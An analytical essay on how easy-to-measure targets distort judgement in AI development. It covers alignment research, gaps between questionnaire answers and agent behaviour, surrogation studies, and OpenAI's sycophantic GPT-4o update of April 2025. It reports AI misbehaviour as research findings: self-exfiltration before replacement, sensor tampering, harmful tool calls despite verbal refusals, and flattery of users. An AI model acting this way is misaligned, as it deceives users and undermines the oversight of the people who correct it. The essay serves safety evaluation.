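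This case fits an error of judgement better than the others in this section. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict health needs, a better target was available, and the manufacturer began to change course once somebody measured the outcome it had neglected. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prospect of a published finding of racial bias also gave the manufacturer a new incentive to change. Its customers, who include insurers, may have wanted to find expensive patients anyway. And a company that copies an industry standard may never have compared the alternatives.

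The case led the US Congress to ask a federal agency in 2020 to review the use of race and ethnicity in health-care algorithms, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) recounts. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case to examine which patient characteristics a model should use when its target is a flawed proxy. More information does not always help. Living near a specialist, for example, might make somebody's care cost more without making them any sicker, so including it could improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need. Five years after the original study, hospitals still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models already in use were biased, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024).

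### Why researchers reuse datasets

CarCorp and the hospitals took their targets from records that they or their suppliers already held. Researchers who develop new machine-learning methods more often take whole datasets from one another. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this practice in papers published between 2015 and 2020, before the current generation of language models. There were 43,140 papers, according to Koch's 2023 summary of the work, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*. They followed communities working on particular tasks and measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all datasets are used equally and approaches 1 if nearly all use goes to a single one. They found that researchers in these communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the elite institutions behind the successful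 ones gained outsized influence.

This is partly because poorer institutions often can't afford to make a dataset. Koch and colleagues argue that reputation also matters, because researchers gain credibility by competing on a well-known dataset, even where a more specialised one would suit the problem better. Popular datasets then become more popular still, which the paper calls a "Matthew Effect", after the biblical saying that the rich get richer.

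If researchers know that a specialised dataset would be better but expect reviewers to prefer the famous one, they are responding to a private incentive. If every group would benefit from a new dataset but none wants to pay for it, they are free-riding. If papers that use an unfamiliar dataset are harder to publish, the published record will look narrower than the work researchers did. Counts of dataset use can't distinguish between these explanations, and they provide no direct evidence that anybody misjudged a dataset's value.

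There is also a good case for reusing datasets. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic engineering (computing and sensing modelled on the nervous system), points out that reuse reduces the need to collect data and lets a field compare methods and track its progress. If forty groups have published results on the same dataset, a newcomer can compare a method with all forty by running it once, whereas a new dataset would require rerunning the other forty. Even a mediocre dataset may therefore be worth using, as long as progress on it carries over to the problem people care about.

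Recent figures from two smaller fields show that researchers often reuse datasets but do not always concentrate on a few. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found 172 open datasets in use across 204 papers on educational data. About two thirds of the datasets had appeared before, but the papers used each one less than twice on average. Two prize-winning datasets were used six times each, but another prize-winner was used only once. In neuromorphic engineering, researchers cite about 14 existing datasets for every new one released, according to *LAND*. That figure is harder to interpret because some papers introduce a dataset alongside a more important contribution, and researchers may cite them for that contribution without using the data.

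Reusing a dataset is harder to defend when its origins no longer suit the purpose. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a set of medical records from the Pima, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. Machine-learning researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice problem. The historian Joanna Radin traced the dataset's origins and found that taking part in the research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community. The dataset may be adequate for checking that a new method runs correctly, but results on it are much weaker evidence about whether the method would help people with diabetes.

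Researchers can modify an existing dataset instead of using it unchanged or starting from nothing. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to developing datasets, gives the example of First Impressions, a collection of video clips. The second version of the collection kept the same recordings but added transcripts and new labels, including one about job interviews, so that researchers could study how to explain a model's predictions. The health-care researchers similarly kept the model and its inputs but changed the target. The guide also describes datasets that people should no longer use for ordinary work. The Boston house prices dataset, for example, remains public so that others can reproduce old results and study its social bias.

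Withdrawing a dataset is difficult once people depend on it. *Data and its (dis)contents* reports that one dataset went offline in June 2019 after coverage in the *Financial Times*, but copies and derivatives remained available and researchers kept publishing with them. Continuing to use such a dataset lets researchers compare their results with earlier work, but newcomers then adopt a choice that the dataset's makers might no longer defend.

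These studies count named datasets in published papers, so their figures do not apply to the data used to train commercial language models. A company may combine web pages, licensed books, users' conversations and specially written examples, and often keeps the proportions secret. To an outsider, heavy use of web text could reflect either habit or a careful comparison that found the alternatives too expensive.

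A language-model developer has an advantage over CarCorp, which could not tell whether Experian's data would help without buying them. The developer can obtain a sample of a new kind of data, train a small model with and without it, and compare the two before paying for the rest. But the result depends on how the developer measures improvement. If it tests both models only on subjects that the existing data already cover well, data on neglected subjects will appear to add little, and the result will seem to justify leaving those data out.

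## The dispute over easy problems in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have applied the streetlight joke to their own field. Much of their argument concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that most people in the field choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them would remove a likely obstacle to humanity's survival.

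Wentworth takes that claim as given. He links to earlier posts that criticise particular research plans and asks anyone who disagrees to argue there. His essay is about how the field ended up this way, so it has little to persuade readers who doubt that it did.

### Three ways to end up with easy problems

The largest part of Wentworth's explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to another area. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on. His funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he is producing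 something, but can hardly measure whether it affects humanity's survival. If this happens to enough people, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems. Wentworth concedes that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones.

His second mechanism concerns AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's theory, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than the original. Wentworth presents this as a special case of selection, but the executive is selecting theories instead of people, and he has a private incentive to prefer one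 of them.

The third mechanism, which Wentworth calls flinching, happens inside one person's head. Carol, another invented newcomer, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. People could then neither notice a failure nor train the system to avoid it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Afterwards, she may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is useful, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems that can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that people like Carol most often don't ask whether the easy work helps, because their friends treat it as useful.

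Wentworth's remedy mainly addresses flinching, the only one of these mechanisms that requires an error of judgement, and would do nothing about the chief executive. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, because he believes they can often see a way into the hard problems. He would keep them mostly separate from the existing community, though the new group could develop its own pressures to conform.

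### The case for working on what is tractable

A critical review posted under the essay about a year later, apparently by Thomas Kwa, argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work is likely to bring. As an invented example, suppose a year's work has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem worth 100 and a 30% chance of solving an easier one worth 10. The expected value of the year is 1 on the hard problem and 3 on the easier one. But if the easier problem is worth nothing, as Wentworth believes of much current work, so is a 30% chance of solving it. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether tractability matters than about whether the easy problems have any value.

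Researchers also disagree about which problems are both hard and important. Many of the problems they list are observations, such as that nobody understands what goes on inside a large model. Researchers have to turn these into defined questions before they can work on them, and those questions are usually narrower and easier. But a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem risks spending years on one that turns out to be irrelevant. Some critics think this has harmed the field as much as streetlighting has, citing its early concentration on decision theory.

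Carol's excuses look more reasonable given that mathematicians and engineers routinely add a simplifying assumption or solve a special case first, then use what they learned on the full problem. Defenders of incremental work also point to language models. When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, it wrote entertaining stories about unicorns, and it was unclear whether this was a step towards general ability or a curiosity. Developers then scaled up and refined that kind of model to produce ChatGPT.

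The example is a good one, but its supporters chose it in hindsight, and other approaches from the same years led nowhere. The developers of language models could also see whether each new system was better than the last. An alignment researcher may not have that advantage, because a method that works on today's models could fail on a more capable system without anyone noticing. Carol had this problem with the sensors. However, theorists who avoid easy problems get no better feedback, and may get less.

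Another reviewer objected to "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' supposed cognitive deficits, which is a serious weakness in the flinching account. Wentworth writes that a person who flinches will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if somebody argues them out of the first. Nothing the person says can then count against the diagnosis, even though somebody who had weighed the options carefully might give the same reasons as Carol.

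Researchers' behaviour would be better evidence. A funder could give some of them several years of funding that did not depend on visible results. If they moved to harder problems, the need for results had probably been holding them back. If they kept working on easy problems, someone could show them a promising approach to a hard one. On Wentworth's account, those who had been flinching from the hard problem would then take it up, while those who had judged it unimportant would still decline.

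The first reviewer also disputes some of Wentworth's facts, including his description of the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field. The reviewer repeats Leo Gao's point from the original discussion that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth holds alignment to an unusually high standard. Still, the reviewer accepts that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy. If incentives are the main cause, paying people for careful work that is slow to produce results should help more than recruiting physicists.

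### Asking a model what it would do

A narrower criticism of safety research is easier to check because it concerns one type of test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine assessments that describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do, or what would be right. In one example, the model is told to imagine that it is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Such questionnaires are easy to write and mark, and they need little computing power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave a talk on the same argument called *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

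Companies increasingly use language models as agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies it with information, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Drawing conclusions about agents from a questionnaire requires assuming that the model's answers match what it would do inside a scaffold, and that it behaves similarly across the situations it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption.

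They give the example of a model that a company is about to replace. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent would instead receive a mix of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement, and nobody would list its options. It would then act in many small steps, each of which might look harmless, and adjust after each one. The scaffold would also prompt it to plan and remember, which changes how it reaches a decision.

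Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite shows that scaffolds make models more capable but has little bearing on safety. In one study, a scaffold raised the success rate on a mathematical puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. They also cite more relevant evidence from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and the underlying question as open.

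### How far words and actions diverge

Several studies from 2026 measured the gap directly. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted how often models that refused a request in words still attempted the forbidden action by calling a software tool. The share of refusals in which this happened ranged from 1.0% for Claude under instructions that stressed safety to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged tool use. A developer who tested only one set of instructions could therefore get a very misleading result.

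*Lumen-bench* (2026) found a smaller gap overall. It classified 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call. The model complied in 86% of them, and in 8.6% it combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. These contradictory cases made up half of Llama-4-Scout's cases but only about 1% of GPT-4.1's. Three other models made no substantive calls.

In both studies, the models responded to an actual request rather than predicting how they would respond to a hypothetical one. The results are a strong argument against judging an agent by its text alone, but only indirect evidence about questionnaires. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers first asked three models how firmly they would comply with a policy and then put them under pressure to break it. The models expressed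 strong commitment in every run and broke the policy in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, so their promises were mostly accurate. But because every model gave nearly the same answer, the question did not help identify which models were less reliable. The researchers did not test whether a more specific question would have worked better.

A developer choosing between models needs a test that ranks them correctly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with ratings of what they wrote. On a quality close to helpfulness, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With only 25 models, the true correlations could be much higher or lower. The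 difference still suggests that a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges could overestimate how well it works.

A model's self-reports predict its behaviour under some conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that it helps to ask about the specific behaviour, in the same session as the behaviour, and to choose behaviour that doesn't depend much on context. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the match between report and behaviour collapsed when the researchers measured them in separate sessions. Separate sessions are closer to real use, since a company tests a model before its customers talk to it.

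A mismatch between what a model says and what it does need not mean that the model is concealing anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models can correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game and still fail to adapt their own play. A match may also be a coincidence. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that largely separate internal directions (patterns of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken) control what a model says about taking risks and the risks it takes. Training that improves a model's answers might therefore leave its behaviour unchanged.

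This makes questionnaires a poor basis for claims about agents, but it does not show that the people who designed them were biased. Questionnaires suited models that could only chat, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that good ones may still be valid for that use. Researchers have also begun to test agents directly, as one would expect of people who started with an easier problem and then moved on. The accusation of streetlighting fits better when someone still certifies agents using questionnaires, knowing that agent tests exist and that the stakes justify running them.

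### Whether easier work carries over

The wider dispute is also about whether results on easier problems help with harder ones. Some evidence comes from training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that standard alignment training mostly rewards a model for the better of two short text answers, so it resembles a questionnaire more than an agent's work. They cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied this kind of training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

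They also cite a more encouraging case, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Researchers found that this kind of training made models better at resisting harmful requests and substantially reduced covert behaviour.

These two cases concern different kinds of transfer. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to behave well in an easy setting would also behave well in a harder one. With deliberative alignment, a method that helped with one problem also helped when researchers used it on another. Even if Bob's work on debate did not transfer in the first sense, it could in the second, if what he learned helped somebody design a better method later. Wentworth's critics mostly rely on the second kind of transfer, so the failures of chat training do not refute their argument.

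A fair record would need to begin before anyone knew the results. Researchers from both camps could list current projects, say which they consider easy or hard, and write down what later use would count as success. Several years later, independent judges could trace which results others had built on, including those from abandoned projects. They would also have to follow the hard projects and compare the benefits per year of work. Otherwise, either camp could seem to prove its case by picking a few successes or failures from hundreds of easy projects.

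Even this record could not fully settle the dispute, because Wentworth is most concerned with aligning systems far more capable than people. Researchers can study intermediate steps, such as the move from chat to agents or from weaker models to stronger ones. Anyone who thinks success on those steps would prove nothing about the final problem should say what earlier result, if any, would change their mind.

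## Why measured qualities outweigh unmeasured ones

Wentworth's hypothetical researcher Bob keeps his funding because his funders can see his results, even though they can hardly measure whether those results matter. AI companies have a similar problem. A team can count thumbs-up clicks within hours, but it might need months to find out whether the assistant's advice helped anyone.

People may give a quality more weight merely because it is expressed as a number (quantification fixation). They may forget that the number stands for something else (surrogation). Or they may understand the difference but pursue the number because their pay depends on it. All three could lead a team to the same decision, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone which one caused it. OpenAI's release of an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in April 2025 is a good example of this difficulty.

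### The same facts in words and in numbers

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested quantification fixation in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel for a holiday. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had a rating of 5, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had a rating of 3. Half of the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew the range of possible prices and ratings, so they could work out what the symbols meant. Of the people who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

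The symbols might explain part of this, since the gap between $100 and $400 may feel bigger than the gap between one cash symbol and four. Chang and colleagues therefore tried other formats, comparing percentage grades with letter grades, numerical scores with verbal descriptions, and numbers with bar graphs. The table gives the share of participants who chose a particular option, depending on which of its attributes they saw as a number.

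| Option | Chosen when its stronger attribute was a number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was a number |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| The intern with the better management grade and worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| The conference site that was better connected and less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| The worker with the better maths score and worse score at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
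| The charity with better finances and a worse culture score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity (national US sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Participants choosing a worker picked one of two real people and earned five cents for every question that person had answered correctly in a trivia game. In the charity experiments, the researchers gave a dollar to whichever charity the participant chose. They also used social media to advertise a vote on a $1,000 donation, but only 236 of the planned 1,000 people took part. The result, 48.3% against 35.6%, was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant.

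Maths scores predicted success at trivia better than angle scores did. Participants who saw the angle scores as numbers therefore earned 6% less on average than those who saw the maths scores as numbers. So quantifying an attribute can help when it is the more informative one. An AI team may be misled if the easiest quality to quantify is not the most informative.

These comparisons show that the format changed people's choices, but not which format distorted them. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. When both likelihoods were in words, 32.7% chose the engineer more likely to advance. When both were numbers, 27.9% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a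 number and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. Participants could see exactly which number each phrase stood for ("almost certain" meant 95%, for example), so they all had the same information. If the standard is what people chose when the formats matched, putting only one likelihood in numbers distorted their choices.

### Why numbers have this effect

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", the ease of judging how far apart two things are. It is easier to subtract 3 from 5 than to judge the distance between "moderate" and "excellent".

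To test this explanation, the researchers asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a city park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw easy scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4% respectively. The paper describes this as a weakening of the effect, but the difference reversed. People may avoid relying on numbers that are hard to compare.

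The researchers also tested several other explanations. Participants didn't seem to take a number as a hint that somebody considers the attribute important. In a choice between restaurants, about the same proportion rated cost as more important than travelling time whether they saw the cost or the time as a number. Precision doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the effect persisted when the numbers were ranges. Participants remembered numerical attributes slightly better (93.3% against 91.7%), but this did not account for their choices. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people trust numbers more than words. That could matter a great deal in an AI company, because a number from a careful test often deserves more trust than a colleague's impression.

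Being good at mathematics doesn't appear to protect people from this bias. In the national sample, the effect averaged 30 percentage points, and participants' scores on a short test of numerical skill made no detectable difference to it. The effect was larger among people who were more comfortable with numbers, growing by about 10 points for each additional point on a six-point scale of comfort. AI developers are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so they might be especially susceptible. That is a guess, because the study didn't test developers. Most of its participants made a single choice in a survey lasting a few minutes, without colleagues to argue with or a reputation to protect.

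In these experiments, the information about the two attributes was equally good and differed only in format. A product launch committee, however, might be comparing a thumbs-up rate from thousands of conversations with a memo from five testers. If it gives more weight to the rate, the reason may be the larger sample, not the numerical format. To find out, researchers could show the testers' opinions to some committees as ratings out of ten and to others as a memo.

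### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation is losing sight of the difference between a measure and what it is meant to measure. This differs from giving a measured quality too much weight, since people who pay too much attention to a hotel's price still know that price and comfort are different things. If a company uses a survey to measure customer satisfaction, a manager who surrogates will judge every plan by its effect on the survey score, without noticing that the original question was about satisfaction. Psychologists call the underlying process attribute substitution, in which somebody answers an easier question in place of a harder one. For example, a team trying to judge whether an assistant has become more helpful might instead answer whether its thumbs-up rate rose.

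In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) report two experiments in which managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, found more surrogation under performance-related pay than under fixed pay. He found no difference between a company culture that stressed control and one that stressed flexibility. But he split only 80 participants, online workers standing in for managers, across four groups, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

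Pay makes these results harder to interpret, because a manager who earns a bonus for a high score has a reason to pursue it even if they understand its flaws perfectly. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough for people to surrogate, even with no pay attached to it. It also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. The results of *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* fit that theory, since greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This correlation doesn't establish that making people think for longer would reduce surrogation.

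Other experiments have tested ways to reduce surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable benefit. If the same is true in AI development, inviting engineers to discuss what "helpful" means might achieve little unless they also help make the decision. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested a more flexible system of performance measures for decisions about product innovation. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another, conditions familiar to AI companies. Research by Jeremiah Bentley, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, suggests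 that asking people to explain their choices may also help.

Some well-known examples of surrogation may instead be cases of people changing their behaviour to suit a measure. The Inexact Sciences' essay *Surrogation* distinguishes these people from those who come to value the measure itself. Akinyele gives the example of university teachers who raise students' grades near the end of term to get better evaluations. These teachers probably know that generous marking doesn't make them better at teaching. *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, links surrogation to the fraud at the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff opened accounts without customers' permission. An employee who invents an account can hardly believe that it represents a satisfied customer. Explaining a measure's flaws might help people who have come to value the measure itself, but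 the teachers and bank staff probably knew about the flaws already.

After the fraud, Wells Fargo replaced its emphasis on one standard with several customer-focused measures, according to NC State's ERM Initiative. This is consistent with the finding that using several measures causes less surrogation than using one. But using several measures for an AI assistant may not help much if flattery can raise them all.

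Giving up on measurement would not help either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* defends metrics against a perceived intellectual backlash. The historian Jerry Muller, a prominent critic quoted in the article, also accepts measurement in principle and objects only to its excessive or inappropriate use. A company that ignored numbers would have to rely on its managers' intuitions, which can be wrong in ways that are harder for others to check.

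### How a bonus can reduce the value of work

A team can neglect an unmeasured quality even if everyone on it reasons well. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of people who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. The model explains why strongly rewarding a measurable task can harm work on the others.

Take a team with 100 hours to spend on two qualities of an assistant. It spends *a* hours on one that the company measures, such as the thumbs-up rate, and *b* hours on one that it doesn't, such as whether the advice still looks good a month later. Suppose that the true value of the work is

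√a + √b.

Because of the square roots, each additional hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best plan is to spend 50 hours on each task, which yields about 14.1.

Now suppose the team gives the unmeasured quality a weight of only 0.2, so that it maximises

√a + 0.2√b.

The team will move hours to the measured quality until an extra hour would add the same amount to either part of this sum. That happens when 1/(2√a) = 0.2/(2√b), so b = 0.04a. The team then spends about 96 hours on the measured quality and 4 on the other. The true value falls to about 11.8, a loss of 17%.

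| Weight on the unmeasured quality | Hours on the measured quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 61 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 17% |
| 0 | 100 | 29% |

Slightly favouring measured qualities over unmeasured ones does almost no harm, so an outsider who notices that a team favours its metrics hasn't yet found a serious problem. The harm becomes large only when the team nearly ignores the unmeasured qualities.

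The low weight could result from quantification fixation or surrogation, but it could equally come from pay. Suppose the team cares equally about both qualities, and the company offers it a bonus worth 4√a. The team now maximises 5√a + √b, so it spends the same 96 hours on the measured quality as before. If the company doubles the bonus, the team spends about 99 hours on the measured quality and the loss grows to 22%, even though the team's understanding of the product hasn't changed.

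A bonus may also make people work harder. With the original bonus, the team would have to work about 144 hours to produce as much value as 100 hours split evenly. Whether the bonus is worth offering therefore depends partly on how much extra effort it brings.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, people decide how much to work as well as how to divide their time. In one version, they are willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary and find an hour on any task equally tiring, so they are happy to divide their time however the employer asks. But if the employer offers even a small bonus for one task, every hour on that task pays better, so they abandon the others. If the work is worthless without the neglected tasks, the best bonus is zero, even when performance on the rewarded task can be measured perfectly.

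The sum √a + √b is less strict than this, because plenty of one quality can make up for a lack of the other. Some qualities of an assistant can't make up for each other in this way. For example, advice that is pleasant to read but false may have no value.

According to the model, an employer should weaken the bonus or divide the work differently. It could give the measurable tasks to one group and the hard-to-measure ones to another group on a flat salary. An AI company, for example, might exclude the people who investigate an assistant's long-term effects from any bonus scheme that depends on clicks. Those people would still need some influence over launches for this to make a difference.

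*Misaligned Agents* (2026) examines one reason employers use strong incentives despite their drawbacks. Managers know things that their employers don't, and incentives encourage them to act on that knowledge. When the measures are imperfect, however, managers may use the same knowledge to find easy ways of raising their scores. In that analysis, the best contract gives more weight to qualities the employer can measure well than to those it measures badly. An employer might therefore reward two qualities unequally while valuing them equally, so unequal bonuses don't prove that anyone misjudged what matters.

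Some evidence suggests that workers respond as the multitask model predicts. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes a study of Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, who made less effort to help colleagues when promotion depended on individual performance. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) examines whether customer surveys have a similar effect. Customers can rate only what they notice right away, so ratings might encourage staff to put friendliness ahead of technical quality that customers can't easily judge. Users who rate an assistant's answer are in much the same position.

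### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. During training, the company combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which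 had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an invented example shows how they could still cause trouble in combination. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.00 and an agreeable one 0.80. Clicks add 0.12 to the candid answer and 0.27 to the agreeable one, for totals of 1.12 and 1.07, so training still favours the candid answer. Another change adds 0.08 to the agreeable answer. By itself, this change would also leave the candid answer ahead, by 1.00 to 0.88. With both changes, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.12. A company that tested the changes only separately would miss this.

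In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, and that this model proved too easy to exploit. He also reports the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click on a button.

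Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks without involving users. The results generally looked good. The company then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.

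Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly dealt with direct harm by malicious users.

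OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It had completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

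OpenAI also promised to change its process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what staff noticed when they used a model. For some updates, volunteers would try the model before its general release. The company would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

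### Bias, incentive or a reasonable decision

Sycophancy is easy to recognise in hindsight, but OpenAI's decision-makers had only vague warnings. Testers used to one version may find any change in tone a little strange. Lambert says that odd models are common in AI development and that researchers can struggle to work out what, if anything, is wrong with them. Given such vague warnings and the option to restore the old version quickly if the launch went badly, the decision to launch looks more reasonable than it did a week later.

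The main problem with this defence is that the favourable A/B results were weak evidence that the update helped users. OpenAI relied partly on users' clicks both to train the update and to judge it, so a good result could reflect either help or flattery. The same may be true of users' preferences between two answers. Users' immediate reactions in a short trial are also a poor guide to whether agreeable advice helps them over several months.

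Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they report unease, the probability of a fault is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

If 90% of sound updates and only 30% of faulty ones do well in an A/B test, a good result lowers the probability that an update is faulty from 25% to 10%. But if users like faulty updates as much as sound ones, the probability stays at 25%. A larger trial would not change this, because if the fault is flattery, for example, adding ten thousand users would only confirm that users enjoy it.

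OpenAI had some reason to suspect that it was in the second situation, since it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o and had just added a reward that depended on users' approval. Besides launching or withholding the update, it could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, or spent a few days testing whether the model agreed with users who were wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone considered either option.

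This suggests an error of judgement similar to the one Chang and colleagues studied. Lambert offers a similar diagnosis, writing that trusting measurements over gut feelings is central to how researchers and engineers work. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and argues that so many measurements can easily make people believe they have covered everything important. If he is right, OpenAI's many measures didn't protect it from the problem, perhaps because none of them measured sycophancy.

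Still, a mistake about what a test can reveal may not be quantification fixation. The decision-makers might have made the same mistake if a colleague had told them, without giving figures, that most users were pleased. Surrogation is even harder to establish. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, so the company knew the difference between the evaluations and usefulness at least when it wrote its account. People can know this in general and forget it in a launch meeting, but only the meeting's records could show whether they did.

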